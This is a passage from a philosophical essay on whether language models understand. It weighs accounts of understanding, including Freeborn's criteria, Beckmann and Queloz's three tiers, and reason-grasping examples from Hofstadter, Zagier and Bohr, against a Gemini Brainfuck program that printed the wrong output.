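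This hypothesis fits the uneven performance of language models well, but if we count every success as understanding and every failure as a fracture, no result could count against it. To test it, we need to predict which successes go together. Freeborn borrows an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory unified if evidence for one part supports the others. We could apply this to a model's grasp of Brainfuck's brackets. A model that uses one rule for them and gets a loop right in one program should be much more likely to get loops right in very different programs. If its understanding is fractured, success in one kind of program should be a poor predictor of success in another. Researchers could measure this in a small invented language, with and without weight decay during training.

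### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The evidence for it in large models is good, and Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature.

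State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz explain how a network can store such facts. Part of each layer turns its input into a longer list of numbers, filters out the weak ones and converts the result back to the original length. The weights for this last step can add the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" whenever the direction for the bridge is strongly active. Interventions on language models indicate that the models mostly add facts in this part of the layer. Training fixes these connections, so a model also needs a way to track facts that change as it reads. Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT's internal board as evidence that models can do this.

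Beckmann and Queloz respond to an objection to the Othello evidence. A climate model has no variable for the jet stream, but an expert can find the jet stream in its winds. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so, according to the objection, finding the board in Othello-GPT with a probe doesn't show that Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe is enough to read the board from the model's activations, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, and that changing the board represented in those activations changes the moves the model predicts.

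The second answer is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz note that Li and colleagues found some of the same spatial pattern, though much less clearly, in probes trained on random projections of the moves. The third isn't enough on its own either, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model would also change its forecast. The best reply combines the first and third answers. Othello-GPT has a simple variable for each square, and its later layers use these variables to choose a move, while the climate model has nothing comparable for the jet stream.

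Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. The clearest example is again the small network that learned clock arithmetic. The evidence for large models is much more mixed, as the studies of addition show, so the case that they understand gets weaker at higher tiers. But a small network can reach the top tier in one narrow subject, so the tiers are more useful for comparing the mechanisms behind particular tasks than for ranking whole systems.

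### Knowing what happens and knowing why

Under all the accounts so far, tracking the state of a program would count a good deal toward a model's understanding. *Beyond World Models* uses three examples from philosophers and scientists to argue that tracking states can fall short of human understanding.

The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, which tests whether a number is prime using dominoes that stand up again after they fall. We set up 641 dominoes in a row as the input and knock over the first. Another domino in the machine, which falls only if the machine finds a divisor, stays standing. Someone who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that none of its neighbours fell, and none of their neighbours either, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

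The second example is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that one can check every step of a proof and still not understand why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier's famous one-sentence proof shows this well. It proves that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, we list all the positive whole numbers x, y and z with

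x² + 4yz = 13.

There are three solutions: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs up solutions and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of solutions is odd. Here it pairs the second with the third. Swapping y and z pairs them differently, but an odd number of solutions can't all have partners, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged, which means that its y and z are equal. That solution is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Anyone can check this, but the first pairing rule consists of three strange-looking formulas, and the proof doesn't show how anyone would think of them.

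The third example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that picturing the jumps isn't enough to understand the theory. One also has to know which problem it solves: atoms give off light only at certain frequencies, and fixed orbits explain why.

One reply is that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". *Beyond World Models* objects that if we may add any state we like, the idea of a world model becomes too flexible to explain anything. This objection is fair when a theorist adds such states only on paper, but much weaker when researchers can look for a state in a network and fail to find it. For example, Claude has a feature for functions that add, which responds to what a function does rather than to its name, and nobody had to assume in advance that it existed. If a network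 had a similar state for primes, and changing that state changed its predictions about the dominoes, the network would have more than a record of which dominoes had fallen.

Tracking every domino also takes more work. With 643 dominoes in the input row, someone who only tracks states has to follow the whole process again, while someone who knows what the machine does only has to check that 643 is prime. This part of the difference comes from having a more general rule, which the accounts of Freeborn and of Beckmann and Queloz already cover. The examples of Zagier and Bohr are harder to fit into those accounts, because they are about knowing what a step is *for*. Programmers need this knowledge too, since one can follow a program line by line and still not know why its author wrote it that way.

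### One wrong program

Gemini's Brainfuck program printed 1111 instead of 1000. The table shows what each account could conclude from the program alone.

| Account | What it would say about the wrong program | What else it would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Block's argument | Behaviour doesn't settle the question | Did Gemini work out the program or assemble stored pieces? |
| Searle's argument | Gemini doesn't understand, and wouldn't if the program were right | Nothing about the program or its activations would help |
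| Ability-based | One piece of evidence against an ability to write Brainfuck | How does Gemini do on many new programs? |
| Model-based | Weak evidence, because a slip could have the same effect | Do any internal states follow the cells and the pointer? |
| Freeborn's criteria | At most a partial understanding in this case | Can Gemini predict what programs print, and do changes such as `><` affect its predictions? |
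| Three tiers | It may have the concept of a loop and still lose track of the cells | Does a state for loops in Python also respond to Brainfuck's brackets? Does a probe find the cells' contents, and does Gemini use them? |
| Grasp of reasons | Undecided, even if Gemini tracks every cell | Can Gemini say why the loop is there and reuse it for something else? |

The last question is easy to test. The loop in Gemini's program puts 50 in each of four cells, because 50 is close to the codes for the digits 0 to 9, which run from 48 to 57. A programmer who knows this and wants to print 2026 will keep the loop and replace everything after it with

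`>.>--.>.>++++.`

If a system had learned only what such programs look like, there would be no particular reason to expect it to keep one half and change the other. Gemini's correct explanation of how to get from 50 to 49 and 48 is some evidence that it understood the loop's purpose, though the same explanation may have appeared in its training data.

A wrong program isn't enough, on any of these accounts, to show that Gemini has no concept of what the commands do. Searle's argument does imply that Gemini has no such concept, but it would imply the same if the program were correct. An ability-based account comes closest to making the mistake count as evidence, but it requires a pattern of failures, weighed against the successes. The sceptical argument therefore needs more support than its examples of plausible code that doesn't work.

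### Does understanding come in degrees?

The evidence about language models is hard to explain unless understanding comes in degrees. Worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9, but it would be strange to say that they took the model from no understanding to full understanding. Freeborn proposes measuring the degree of understanding by how much a system compresses the lasting regularities of its subject, and by how many kinds of irrelevant change its predictions withstand. Of the accounts discussed here, Freeborn's and Beckmann and Queloz's fit the uneven results best, because both predict that a system will understand some things well and closely related things badly.

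One problem is that there may be no single scale for understanding. LOOK-UP was more accurate on the test, while EQUATION covered more cases. The same problem arises when we compare GPT-5.4 and its interpreter with a student who learned Brainfuck's eight commands this morning. The student can trace a ten-command program on paper and explain every step, but by the end of the week still couldn't write a program that adds two whole numbers. GPT-5.4 can write that program, but without a generator it fails on most of the problems. We can't say which of them understands Brainfuck better until we choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues likewise find that "deeper" means something different on each account, such as more basic principles on one and success in a wider range of cases on another.

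Another problem with treating understanding as a matter of degree is that very simple systems can qualify too easily. A thermostat arguably meets Freeborn's four criteria to a tiny extent, because it has a part that tracks the temperature, a fixed connection to the room and a way of using the result. He could accept this, since he wants a thin account, but a sceptic who denies that language models understand doesn't mean to rank them below thermostats. Sceptics usually have a threshold in mind, and they need to say where it is. If the threshold is having a single general rule, most people fail it in most subjects. Some models pass in some subjects if the threshold is instead being able to recover when familiar methods stop working.

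### Should we stop saying "understands"?

Some of these arguments would disappear if researchers reported only specific findings. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety, another has found that the system scores well on tests, a third knows how it was trained, and a fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. They could all be right about their evidence and still disagree. A clinic considering the system would learn more from the four findings than from a verdict on whether it "understands" anxiety.

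The word "understand" can also bring in assumptions that hold for people but not for machines. Chen and colleagues mention that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a person scores well, we take it as a sign of other abilities a lawyer needs, because in people those abilities tend to go with a high score. "GPT-4 understands the law" suggests those other abilities much more strongly than "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" does.

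On the other hand, that inference is what makes the word useful. If a colleague understands Brainfuck, we expect her to be able to trace a program, find a mistake, explain the code and adapt it to a new purpose, without testing each ability first. A list of separate findings doesn't tell us what to expect in cases it doesn't cover. More specific words don't end the disagreement either, since researchers also dispute what it takes for a network to "represent" something. *Beyond World Models* similarly declines to define understanding because any definition would move the argument to the words in the definition.

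The word "understanding" is therefore more useful for a system that has all of these abilities whenever it has one. The models tested so far often have one without the others. A model may define a concept but misapply it, or explain a program correctly but write a different one. For such models, it is safer to name the specific ability. If future models have all of these abilities whenever they have one, we will lose little precision by saying that they understand.

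Chen and colleagues would keep the word "understand", but they ask people who use it to say which system they mean, what it is supposed to understand, and on which account. "GPT-5.4 understands Brainfuck" would become "GPT-5.4, when it can run its code, can write Brainfuck programs for a wide range of short problems." The second sentence is an ability-based claim supported by good evidence. A model-based claim about the same system would need evidence from its activations.
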